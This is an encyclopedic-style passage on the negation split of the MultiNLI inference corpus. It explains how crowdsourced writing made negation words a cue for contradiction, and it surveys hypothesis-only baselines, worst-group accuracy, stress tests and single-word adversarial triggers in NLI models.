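# The negation split of MultiNLI: how a word cue in crowdsourced data became a test of robust training

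## The inference task and how MultiNLI was written

MultiNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, is a collection of about 433,000 pairs of English sentences that three researchers at New York University first released in 2017. Each pair has a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers train language models on the pairs and test how well the models predict the labels.

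Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each MultiNLI pair to fit a given label, and in 2018 researchers showed that a simple classifier could often guess the label from that sentence alone. Negation words such as "no" and "never" were among the clues because they appear mostly in contradictions. In 2019 another team created the negation split by sorting the pairs into six groups, based on which of the three labels a pair has and whether its second sentence contains one of four negation words. Researchers now also use MultiNLI to evaluate training methods meant to keep models from relying on shortcuts, commonly by measuring a model's accuracy on its worst group.

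### The task and its three labels

In natural language inference, a system receives a premise, which it takes as given, and judges whether a hypothesis follows from it. For example, the premise might be "The ferry left the harbour an hour late because of fog." The hypothesis "The ferry was delayed" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "The passengers complained to the crew" is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether they did. "The ferry left on schedule" is a contradiction, because it cannot be true if the premise is.

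Definitions of entailment differ in how strictly they read "must" and "cannot". In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, which describes a competition for language systems, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) used a logical test, under which a second sentence is entailed if it cannot be false when the first is true, and contradicted if it is false whenever the first is true. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) gives a looser definition as standard, requiring only that a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. MultiNLI follows the looser approach. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) describe the judge as a reasonable person who has read the premise.

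In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) used a looser definition of contradiction, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

Contradiction also depends on whether the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Neither assumption works as a general rule. Readers who always assume a shared event would have to label a Supreme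 Court appointment and somebody's lunch a contradiction, while those who never do would find contradictions only between broad general claims.

### From photo captions to ten genres

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, addressed this by tying both sentences in each of its 570,152 pairs to one photograph. The premises were existing photo captions, and about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without the photo and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, which described two dogs running through a field, the true caption mentioned animals outdoors, the possible one had puppies chasing a stick, and the false one put the pets on a couch.

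In this procedure, workers write each sentence to fit a label they have already been given. To produce a contradiction, a worker writes a false sentence in a box marked for one, rather than looking for a contradiction in existing text. The method guarantees equal numbers of the three labels and is cheap enough to produce hundreds of thousands of pairs. But any habit a worker has when writing false sentences enters the data under the contradiction label.

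MultiNLI used the same procedure with different premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, considered captions too narrow because literal descriptions of visible scenes seldom involve time, belief or possibility. They drew premises from ten genres of American English. Nine came from the Open American National Corpus: telephone calls, face-to-face conversations, government documents, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, articles from *Slate*, travel guides, and short pieces on linguistics from *Verbatim*. The tenth was fiction. The 387 workers came through a different platform, Hybrid, and saw instructions adapted to the genre. For non-fiction, they had to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation in the premise, one that might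 be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

| Part of MultiNLI | Pairs | Genres | Source of the label | Labels public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 392,702 | Fiction, government, *Slate*, telephone, travel | The writer | Yes |
| Development, matched | 10,000 | The five training genres | Majority of five votes | Yes |
| Development, mismatched | 10,000 | The other five | Majority of five votes | Yes |
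| Test, matched | 10,000 | The five training genres | Majority of five votes | No |
| Test, mismatched | 10,000 | The other five | Majority of five votes | No |

Four workers besides the sentence's writer labeled each development and test pair. With the writer's label, each pair had five votes, and a label with at least three became the gold label. The gold label matched the writer's in 92.6% of cases and differed in 5.6%. In the remaining 1.8%, no label received three votes, and these pairs stay in the files with a dash in place of a label. Users normally drop them, which is why Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MultiNLI)* lists 9,815 and 9,832 development pairs instead of 10,000 each.

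The training pairs did not go through this check. Each pair's label comes from the box in which the worker typed the sentence. If other readers rejected training labels as often as they rejected the labels they checked, they would reject about 7 in 100, or some 29,000 pairs. That rate is low for the corpus as a whole, but wrong labels could have a larger effect in a small group of unusual pairs.

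Researchers can get a score on the test pairs by submitting their predictions to Kaggle, a competition site. Williams, Nangia and Bowman explain on the corpus's web page, *MultiNLI*, that researchers can also use GLUE, a benchmark that combines several language tasks. Hiding the test labels protects the test from tuning, but it also prevents sorting the test pairs by label, so work on groups has to rely on the training and development files.

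### Why a false sentence so often contains a "no"

A worker asked to write a false sentence for the ferry premise has to stay on the subject and contradict the premise. "The ferry never left the harbour" needs only the word "never" to do both. Other methods need a number to change, an adjective with an opposite, or an activity that rules out another. Negation works on nearly any statement, including abstract ones from a government report, where there is no scene to alter.

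The pay for this work encourages speed. When Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) collected new data by the MultiNLI procedure for *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, they paid $0.40 for a hypothesis about a news sentence and $0.30 for one about a Wikipedia sentence. At their target wage of $15 an hour, a worker has between one and two minutes to read the sentence, then think of a hypothesis and type it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggested that workers adopt rules of thumb to write quickly, and called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. They also suspected that the SNLI instructions had introduced some of these patterns, since generic words like "animals" and "outdoors" became typical of entailments. That explanation does not extend easily to negation, because the false caption in the SNLI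 example puts the pets on a couch and contains no negation word.

*OCNLI* (2020), which describes a Chinese inference dataset, also names negating a sentence as one of the simplest ways to write a contradiction. To discourage this, the dataset's creators asked workers for three hypotheses per label, allowed a negation word in only one of the three contradictions, and cut the pay of workers who broke the rule.

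The best evidence that the empty box matters comes from an experiment that compared empty boxes with prefilled ones. Bowman and colleagues (2020) had a pool of 19 professional annotators write 8,500 pairs under each of several arrangements. With empty boxes, as in MultiNLI, negation was again strongly tied to contradiction, and 231 of the 255 occurrences of "never" in the hypotheses were in contradictions. In another arrangement, each box already contained a copy of the premise, which the annotator could edit. One annotator made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote". The strong tie between negation and contradiction largely disappeared in this arrangement, and neither "no" nor "never" was among the four words most closely tied to a label. One of the four was "refused", which went with contradiction in 13 of 15 cases, so annotators still used denial to some extent. The same people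 worked under several arrangements in turn and received feedback throughout, which may have helped the later ones a little. Even so, the difference is large enough to make the layout of the task a likely cause.

When workers did not start from an empty box, the data was cleaner, but models trained on it did worse when researchers moved them to other language tasks. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the artifacts were tolerable given the variety that free writing produces. Vania and colleagues had programs pair up existing sentences and asked workers only to label them, which gave poorer training data and made word overlap a stronger clue to the label. In the Wikipedia pairs, the two sentences of an entailment shared 53% of their distinct words on average, against 32% for a contradiction; in pairs that workers had written, the figures were 31% and 23%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited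 Text* (2025) identifies give-away words in model-written inference data too, among them a capitalised "There" for entailment.

Negation is still a legitimate way to express contradiction. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 naturally occurring contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, and 17.6% of them rested on negation. The share was 8.8% in a set of pairs built for an earlier inference competition. Mismatched numbers were more common in the natural collection, at 29%, often because a later report had updated an earlier one. That collection is small and hand-collected, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but it suggests that negation is an ordinary means of contradiction and that most contradictions don't use it.

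A negation word does not determine the label by itself. "Nobody on the ferry left the harbour on time" follows from the ferry premise even though it contains "nobody". The word's effect on the label depends on what the premise states. Gururangan and colleagues therefore attributed the problem to the proportions of the data. The collection contains too many pairs of the same kind, even though an artifact does not make any single pair wrong.

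Williams and colleagues noticed the imbalance in MultiNLI before it became a research topic. They tagged negation with a grammatical parser, so the tag covered more than a short list of words. Of the development pairs, 31% were tagged, and 48% of those were contradictions, compared with about a third if the labels were evenly spread. They called the effect slight, and said that their baseline models did a little better on these pairs than on the rest and might be using negation to predict contradiction.

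An older precedent came from SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs that its makers built largely by rewriting captions. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, found that a classifier whose only feature was whether either sentence contained "not", "no" or "nobody" correctly identified 86.4% of the contradictions and none of the entailments. Marelli and colleagues, who had organised the competition on SICK, acknowledged that its entailment task relied too much on negative words and called using them as a cue very brittle.

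### Cues, groups and worst-group accuracy

A cue is any surface property of a sentence pair that helps predict the label. It can be a word, the length of the hypothesis, or the number of words the two sentences share. A model that relies on a cue can score well, because test pairs from the same workers contain the same cue in the same proportions. To detect this reliance, one has to measure the model's accuracy separately on the pairs where the cue predicts the wrong label.

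Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the data into groups of pairs that share a label and a value of a chosen attribute. With a yes-or-no attribute, two labels give four groups and MultiNLI's three labels give six. If a model gets c of the n pairs in a group right, its accuracy on that group is c/n. Average accuracy is the sum of the c's divided by the sum of the n's, so large groups dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest c/n, whatever the group's size.

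An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, half of them contradictions, and a model must decide only whether each pair is a contradiction. A negation word appears in 200 hypotheses, and 180 of those belong to contradictions. The word is therefore a strong cue, raising the chance of a contradiction from 50% to 90%. The model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word. It judges the other 800 pairs by their meaning and gets 95% of them right.

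| Group | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| Contradiction, no negation word | 320 | 304 | 95% |
| Not a contradiction, negation word | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Not a contradiction, no negation word | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

Average accuracy is 94% and worst-group accuracy is 0%. If the model got all 20 pairs in the failing group right and its other predictions stayed the same, average accuracy would rise only to 96%, while worst-group accuracy would rise to 95%.

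The failing group is also small enough that a few odd or mislabelled pairs can change its score a lot, since each of its 20 pairs counts for five percentage points. In a real case, unlike an invented one, nobody knows the model's rule in advance. A low score on one group is then only a reason to suspect the cue, because the pairs in that group may also be harder than the others or mislabelled more often.

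## 2018: Labels predicted from the hypothesis alone

Researchers measure how much a dataset's hypotheses reveal about the labels by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. This hypothesis-only classifier cannot compare the hypothesis with the premise, so any accuracy above chance must come from the hypothesis. According to slides from a Stanford course, a student, Leonid Keselman, observed in a 2016 project that such classifiers do well. In 2018, three groups published the experiment in parallel. One group, Gururangan and colleagues, identified the negation words later used in the negation split.

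### How often the hypothesis was enough

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of single words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on the hypotheses and labels of each dataset and compared it with a rule that always predicts the most common label.

| Accuracy on the test set | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
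|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

For MultiNLI, the fastText classifier also used four-character strings and ignored words that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data. Two other classifiers, one of them an inference model with its premise input removed, produced similar results, so the finding does not depend on fastText. Accuracy was only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched test set, whose genres are absent from the training data, than on the matched set, so the classifier had mostly learned patterns that workers repeat whatever the subject.

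Gururangan and colleagues concluded that annotation artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. This overstates the artifacts' effect, because a classifier with no information would still get about a third of the pairs right. If fastText recognised some pairs by their cues and gave the most common label for the rest, it would have to recognise about half of the SNLI pairs and a little over a quarter of the MultiNLI pairs to reach the accuracies in the table.

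### Scoring the words

To find out which words carried the information, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of each word with each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction divides how often the word and the label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. The score is zero for an unrelated word and rises as more of the word's occurrences fall under one label. With three equally common labels, the highest possible score is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms, for a word that occurs under only one of them.

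The PMI of "Nobody" with contradiction can be calculated from counts in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), which used 133,629 SNLI training pairs. The word occurred 592 times, and 93% of those occurrences, or about 551, were in contradictions. That gives p(word, label) = 551/133,629 = 0.00412 and p(word) = 592/133,629 = 0.00443. Contradictions make up a third of the pairs, so "Nobody" occurs with contradiction 0.00412 / (0.00443 × 0.333), or about 2.8, times as often as it would by chance. Its PMI is log 2.8, or about 1.03.

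Without a correction, rare words would fill the top of the ranking. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets the maximum score even though five cases could easily be a coincidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts (add-100 smoothing), so that a word ranks high only if it is fairly common and strongly tied to one label. If each word gets 100 extra occurrences under each of the three labels, 651 of the 892 occurrences of "Nobody" are in contradictions, and its score falls from 1.03 to 0.78. The word with five occurrences now has 105 out of 305 in contradictions, and its score falls from 1.10 to 0.03.

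These are the five highest-scoring words for each label, in order. The percentage is the share of that label's training hypotheses that contain the word.

| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | outdoors (2.8%), least (0.2%), instrument (0.5%), outside (8.0%), animal (0.7%) | tall (0.7%), first (0.6%), competition (0.7%), sad (0.5%), favorite (0.4%) | nobody (0.1%), sleeping (3.2%), no (1.2%), tv (0.4%), cat (1.3%) |
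| MultiNLI | some (1.6%), yes (0.1%), something (0.9%), sometimes (0.2%), various (0.1%) | also (1.4%), because (4.1%), popular (0.7%), many (2.2%), most (1.8%) | never (5.0%), no (7.6%), nothing (1.4%), any (4.1%), none (0.1%) |

Gururangan and colleagues name "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction, and these four words later defined the negation attribute. "No" is among the top five words for contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, "never" and "nothing" only in MultiNLI, and "nobody" only in SNLI. "Nobody" was therefore used to sort MultiNLI because of its link to contradiction in SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs.

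The four-word list leaves out two of MultiNLI's top five, "any" and "none". "None" is rare, but "any" occurs in 4.1% of contradictions, about three times as many as contain "nothing". "Any" is not a negation word, though it often follows one. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate contradiction with an example about a woman selling bamboo sticks, in which she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". The negation there is "not", and none of the four words appears.

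The 0.1% for "nobody" looks too low. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions. That phrase alone appears in about 1% of the contradictions. The published percentages probably count only lower-case spellings, while "Nobody" usually opens its sentence. The figures for "tv" fit this explanation. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, lower-case "tv" occurs in about 0.4% of contradictions, which matches the published figure, and "TV" occurs almost as often. If this explanation is right, the MultiNLI percentages also miss hypotheses that begin with "No", "Never" or "Nothing".

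### Other habits that show in the hypotheses

Gururangan and colleagues inferred several habits from the lists, including the use of negation. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". They also replaced exact numbers with "some", "various" or "at least", and removed words that gave a person's gender. These changes make a sentence less specific, which helps keep it true.

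A neutral hypothesis has to add something the premise leaves open. Workers often added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a superlative such as "favorite". They also added a cause or purpose, which accounts for "because". In the neutral hypothesis of the bamboo example, the woman is selling her sticks to help provide for her family.

Contradictions in SNLI often replaced the scene in the caption with an incompatible one. Somebody who is "sleeping" is not doing whatever the caption describes, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothes. Gururangan and colleagues traced "cat" to the many dogs in the photographs. These words depend on the captions, and none of them is among MultiNLI's top five for contradiction, which are four negation words and "any", a word that often accompanies negation. The difference may arise because MultiNLI's premises don't share a common scene to replace.

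Sentence length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels. MultiNLI showed a similar pattern of deletion, but length was a weaker cue there.

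To gauge how much the cues mattered for ordinary models, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into Easy ones, which fastText had classified correctly, and Hard ones, which it had not. They then tested three inference models trained on both sentences of each pair. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on its Hard pairs. On the matched MultiNLI pairs, it scored 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

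### The two parallel studies

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the experiment on ten datasets to see whether the way a dataset was made affects how well its hypotheses alone predict the labels. Their classifier, a neural network adapted from a standard inference model, was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten, with the widest margin on SNLI. The table gives a selection of the results. Accuracy is measured on the test set, except for MultiNLI, where it is measured on the matched development pairs.

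| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote captions | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| FN+ | A program swapped words for supposed paraphrases | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| SPR | Templates filled from another language task | 65.4% | 86.6% |

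Two of these datasets have cues that did not come from workers inventing sentences. In FN+, a bad substitution could turn "the way the system works" into "the road the system works", and such pairs were labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 FN+ hypotheses by hand. Of the ones the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The classifier could apparently use bad grammar as a cue.

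SPR is a different case because its hypotheses are about properties, such as whether the experts in a sentence were sentient. A classifier can answer "yes" for experts and "no" for a campaign from the meanings of the words, without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues regarded this as a separate kind of bias and not strictly wrong, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. A high hypothesis-only score therefore does not prove that a dataset contains artifacts, and researchers have to check what the classifier used.

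For SNLI, Poliak and colleagues computed p(label | word), the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a label, and ranked the words with the highest shares by frequency. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in their count were in contradictions. Three of the top ten words for contradiction were about sleep, and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") expressed that somebody or something was absent. They concluded that workers often avoided contradictions that take careful reasoning, because it was enough to write that a person was asleep or that nobody was there.

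Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, compared SNLI and SICK, two datasets that draw on the same collection of photo captions and share most of their vocabulary. Workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while SICK's makers derived its sentences with rules. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence for a label. On SNLI it scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On SICK it scored 56.7%, the same as always choosing the most common label, and it answered "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test pairs. Tsuchiya suggested that the difference came from how people write.

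The comparison makes that explanation plausible, but the result on SICK is poor evidence that the dataset has no cues. Lai and Hockenmaier had already identified most of SICK's contradictions from negation words in either sentence. Only about 15% of SICK's test pairs are contradictions, so a simple classifier loses little accuracy by never predicting one. A classifier can therefore fail to beat the most common label even when a dataset has cues.

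Tsuchiya also tested what models trained on both sentences had learned by replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. He ran two neural networks on these altered pairs. One network's accuracy on SNLI fell from 76.8% to 54.1%, still far above chance. On the pairs that Naive Bayes had classified correctly, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 66.0%, and on the others it fell from 57.8% to 33.7%, which is about chance. Tsuchiya concluded that on the first set of pairs the networks predict the label from the hypothesis instead of performing inference. But the drop of more than 20 points on those pairs suggests that the network used the premise as well as the hypothesis.

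### Why removing the cues is hard

Gururangan and colleagues warned that even the most informative words are infrequent. By their percentages, "no", "never" and "nothing" together occur in at most 14% of MultiNLI's contradictions, and those contradictions make up less than 5% of all pairs. Their classifier beat the most common label by 18.5 points on the matched test set. Even if these words led it to label every one of those contradictions correctly, they would account for about 5 of the 18.5 points, or somewhat more with capitalised spellings, so most of what it learned came from other cues.

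In SNLI, too, information about the label is spread thinly over many words. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak report that a Naive Bayes classifier limited to the ten most informative words barely beat always guessing the most common label, while one using the full vocabulary reached 64% accuracy. This fits the view of Gururangan and colleagues that workers use many different rules of thumb.

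Deleting the pairs that a cue gives away does not solve the problem, as Gururangan and colleagues explained using the word "no". If one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts that a pair is neutral or an entailment, and a model can use that just as easily. Deletion also removes valid examples, such as pairs that depend on a dog being an animal, and a model that never trains on such pairs may fail to learn the relation.

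Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the artifacts across the labels, since each pair is correct on its own. Román Jaimes later did this by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" was true of boys jumping on a trampoline, and a language model rewrote the premise to put the trampoline inside. The same hypothesis now appears once as an entailment and once as a contradiction, so its wording no longer predicts the label. After extra training on such pairs, a small model got both versions right in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%. However, the same rewriting procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may not carry over to other data.

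Efforts to collect or generate cleaner datasets have had mixed results. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained newer language models on single sentences from ten datasets. In one dataset, people had edited existing sentences to change the label. Accuracy from the hypothesis alone was only 39.0% there, compared with 33.9% from always guessing the most common label, but the training set had only 8,300 pairs, so the classifier also had less to learn from. On a version of SNLI that another team had generated to reduce bias, accuracy from the hypothesis alone was still 65.3%.

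### Whether the writer makes a difference

The 2018 studies suggested that the way workers write gives away the labels, but they did not test this by varying the writers. They also used fairly simple classifiers. With RoBERTa-large, a much stronger language model, Saxon and colleagues reached 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone. The 2018 figures are therefore a lower limit on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

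Restricting one writing habit does not remove the others. The Chinese dataset OCNLI limited negation in contradictions, but Saxon and colleagues still predicted its labels from the hypotheses alone with 61.5% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for always guessing the most common label.

Besides the ease of negating a premise, Román Jaimes suggests that writers tend to treat a caption as a complete description of the scene. If the caption mentions a boy in a pool, "Nobody is in a pool" is plainly false, and anything prominent that the caption leaves out counts as absent. This would explain why writers can contradict a caption in so many ways without any logical conflict between the sentences, though Román Jaimes did not test the idea on writers.

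Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) adapted the MultiNLI procedure to Indonesian in *IndoNLI*, using both "lay" and expert writers. The lay writers were 27 computer science students, and the experts were five of the paper's own authors, each with at least seven years' experience in language processing. The best hypothesis-only classifier scored 59.8% on the students' test pairs and 46.0% on the experts'. Always guessing the most common label would score 36.7% and 34.9%, respectively. Negation was also a weaker cue in the experts' data, where 62% of the occurrences of "tidak", a common Indonesian negation word, were in contradictions, compared with about 80% in the students' data.

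Expertise may not be the reason. The experts, unlike the students, had instructions to spread their pairs over a range of linguistic phenomena and to tag the ones they used. The classifier had also trained only on students' sentences, and Mahendra and colleagues note that the experts may have habits of their own that it could not have learned. The study does show that some of the students' cues work on the experts' sentences too, since 46.0% is still 11 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

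A low hypothesis-only score is informative only if the model was trained on labelled hypotheses from the same writers, because otherwise it has had no opportunity to learn their habits. This condition applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), which describes a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and takes low scores as evidence against simple artifacts. It reports that two language models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

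Replacing people with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023 the instructions SNLI's workers had received, with small format changes, and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% |
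| Mistral 7b | 80% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

Careless labelling does not explain these scores. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI. The models' sentences were far more repetitive than people's. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, and some of the words that predicted a label, such as Llama-2's "Someone" for neutral, came from the examples in the instructions. A classifier trained on the workers' sentences scored higher on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' (72%), so the two sets of sentences share some patterns.

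Mistral used "not" 8,068 times, 94% of them in contradictions. But in the GPT-4 and Llama-2 data, no negation word is among the ten most frequent words that give away a contradiction. Labels could be predicted more reliably from GPT-4's hypotheses than from any others, mainly because they mentioned swimming, reading, cooking and other activities incompatible with what the caption described.

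## 2018 to 2019: Tests of whether trained models rely on negation words

The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 showed that negation words help to predict the label, but not that a model trained on both sentences relies on them. Even a model that labeled every pair correctly by comparing both sentences would answer "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contains "never", because more of those pairs are contradictions. To test whether models relied on such words, researchers changed pairs in ways that kept the correct label and checked whether the model's answer changed. They also wrote new pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

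### A clause that leaves the label unchanged

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began by reading 100 pairs from the matched development set that a leading MultiNLI model had misclassified. They attributed 13% of the errors to negation and 29% to word overlap, and found no obvious cause for 26%. In one of the negation errors, the premise was that enthusiasm for a Broadway show was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model labelled the pair a contradiction.

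To test the negation explanation on a larger scale, they added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the development set. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent" became "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The added clause is always true, so it does not change whether the hypothesis is true, and each pair keeps its label.

Two related tests added a clause without negation, "and true is true". One added it once to the hypothesis, and the other added it five times to the premise. Naik and colleagues ran four strong published models and two simple baselines on all three tests. The table gives accuracy on the matched pairs, where guessing would score about 33%.

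| Model | Original pairs | "and false is not true" | "and true is true" | "and true is true" five times in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-stacked network | 74.2% | 39.5% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Gated-attention network | 73.7% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 49.5% | 53.7% | 48.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 51.4% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
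| Bag-of-words baseline | 63.5% | 43.7% | 53.6% | 48.0% |

The clause with "not" lowered the models' scores by 23 points on average, but the clause without a negation also lowered them by 17. The difference ranged from 3 to 10 points, depending on the model.

The models' mistakes also fit poorly with the negation explanation. If "not" worked as a cue for contradiction, the models would have mislabeled more entailment and neutral pairs as contradictions. Naik and colleagues found no increase in those errors, but they did find more wrong answers of "neutral". They concluded that making the two sentences less similar had a stronger effect than adding a negation word.

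### What else the clause changes

The added clause lowers lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The example's premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history." If "country's" counts as "country", four of the hypothesis's six words occur in it, or 67%. Adding "and false is not true" lowers the share to four of eleven, or 36%, and adding "and true is true" lowers it to 40%. The clause also lengthens the hypothesis, and long hypotheses were more often neutral in the 2018 studies.

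Overlap cannot be the whole explanation. The models also lost between 10 and 26 points when words were added to the premise, which does not reduce the share of the hypothesis's words found there. The added clause is also odd. Human annotators still agreed with the labels of the two "true is true" tests 91% and 85% of the time, but Naik and colleagues don't report agreement for the negation test.

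*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) found the same problem in BERT, a stronger language model that had learned from a large amount of text before it was trained on MultiNLI. The paper reports F1, which combines how many of the pairs with a given label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. With the negation clause, BERT's F1 was 2.4 for entailment and 81.1 for contradiction. BERT therefore recognised almost no entailments, but it cannot have labelled most of them contradictions, because that many errors would have pulled its F1 for contradiction well below 81.

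The stress test therefore shows that models fail to ignore an irrelevant clause, but it is weak evidence that they treat negation as a sign of contradiction. It doesn't rule that out either, because a model could respond to "never" in the main part of a sentence but not to "not" in a strange clause at the end. The clause also contains none of the four words that later defined the negation attribute.

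Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned trained models on a small number of stress-test pairs. With 100 pairs, an inference model called ESIM regained more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on the negation test and stayed accurate on ordinary pairs. They concluded that the test exposes a gap in the training data rather than a limitation of the model. However, Naik and colleagues had found that such learning can be very narrow. After they added the negation clause to a copy of every training pair, the BiLSTM baseline scored 68.9% on the negation test but only 49.0% when the test clause was changed to "green is not red".

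### Single words

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a program to search for individual words that would cause errors on SNLI when placed in front of every hypothesis with a given label. The five most effective words for entailments included "nobody" and "never", although the program was not designed to look for negation. With "nobody" in front, ESIM's accuracy on entailments fell from 89.5% to 0.03%, and another model classified 99.4% of them as contradictions.

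Words that aren't negations also sharply reduce accuracy, so this result doesn't directly prove the shortcut. "Championship" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailments to 0.8%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a randomly chosen word, "sisters", reduced a model's accuracy on entailments from 91% to 0.6%. Almost any unexpected word may be enough to make a model reject an entailment. "Nobody" may also change what the sentence means, in which case the original label no longer applies.

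Swapping words avoids some of these problems because it adds nothing to the pair. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) swapped opposites between premise and hypothesis. If the premise had "sunset" and the hypothesis had "sunrise", the two words traded places and the pair remained a contradiction. ESIM classified 93% of the swapped pairs correctly, but only 68% of those whose opposites did not appear mostly in contradictions in the training data. This is better evidence that models learn associations between words and labels, though the test used opposites rather than negation words.

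### HANS, the test for lexical overlap

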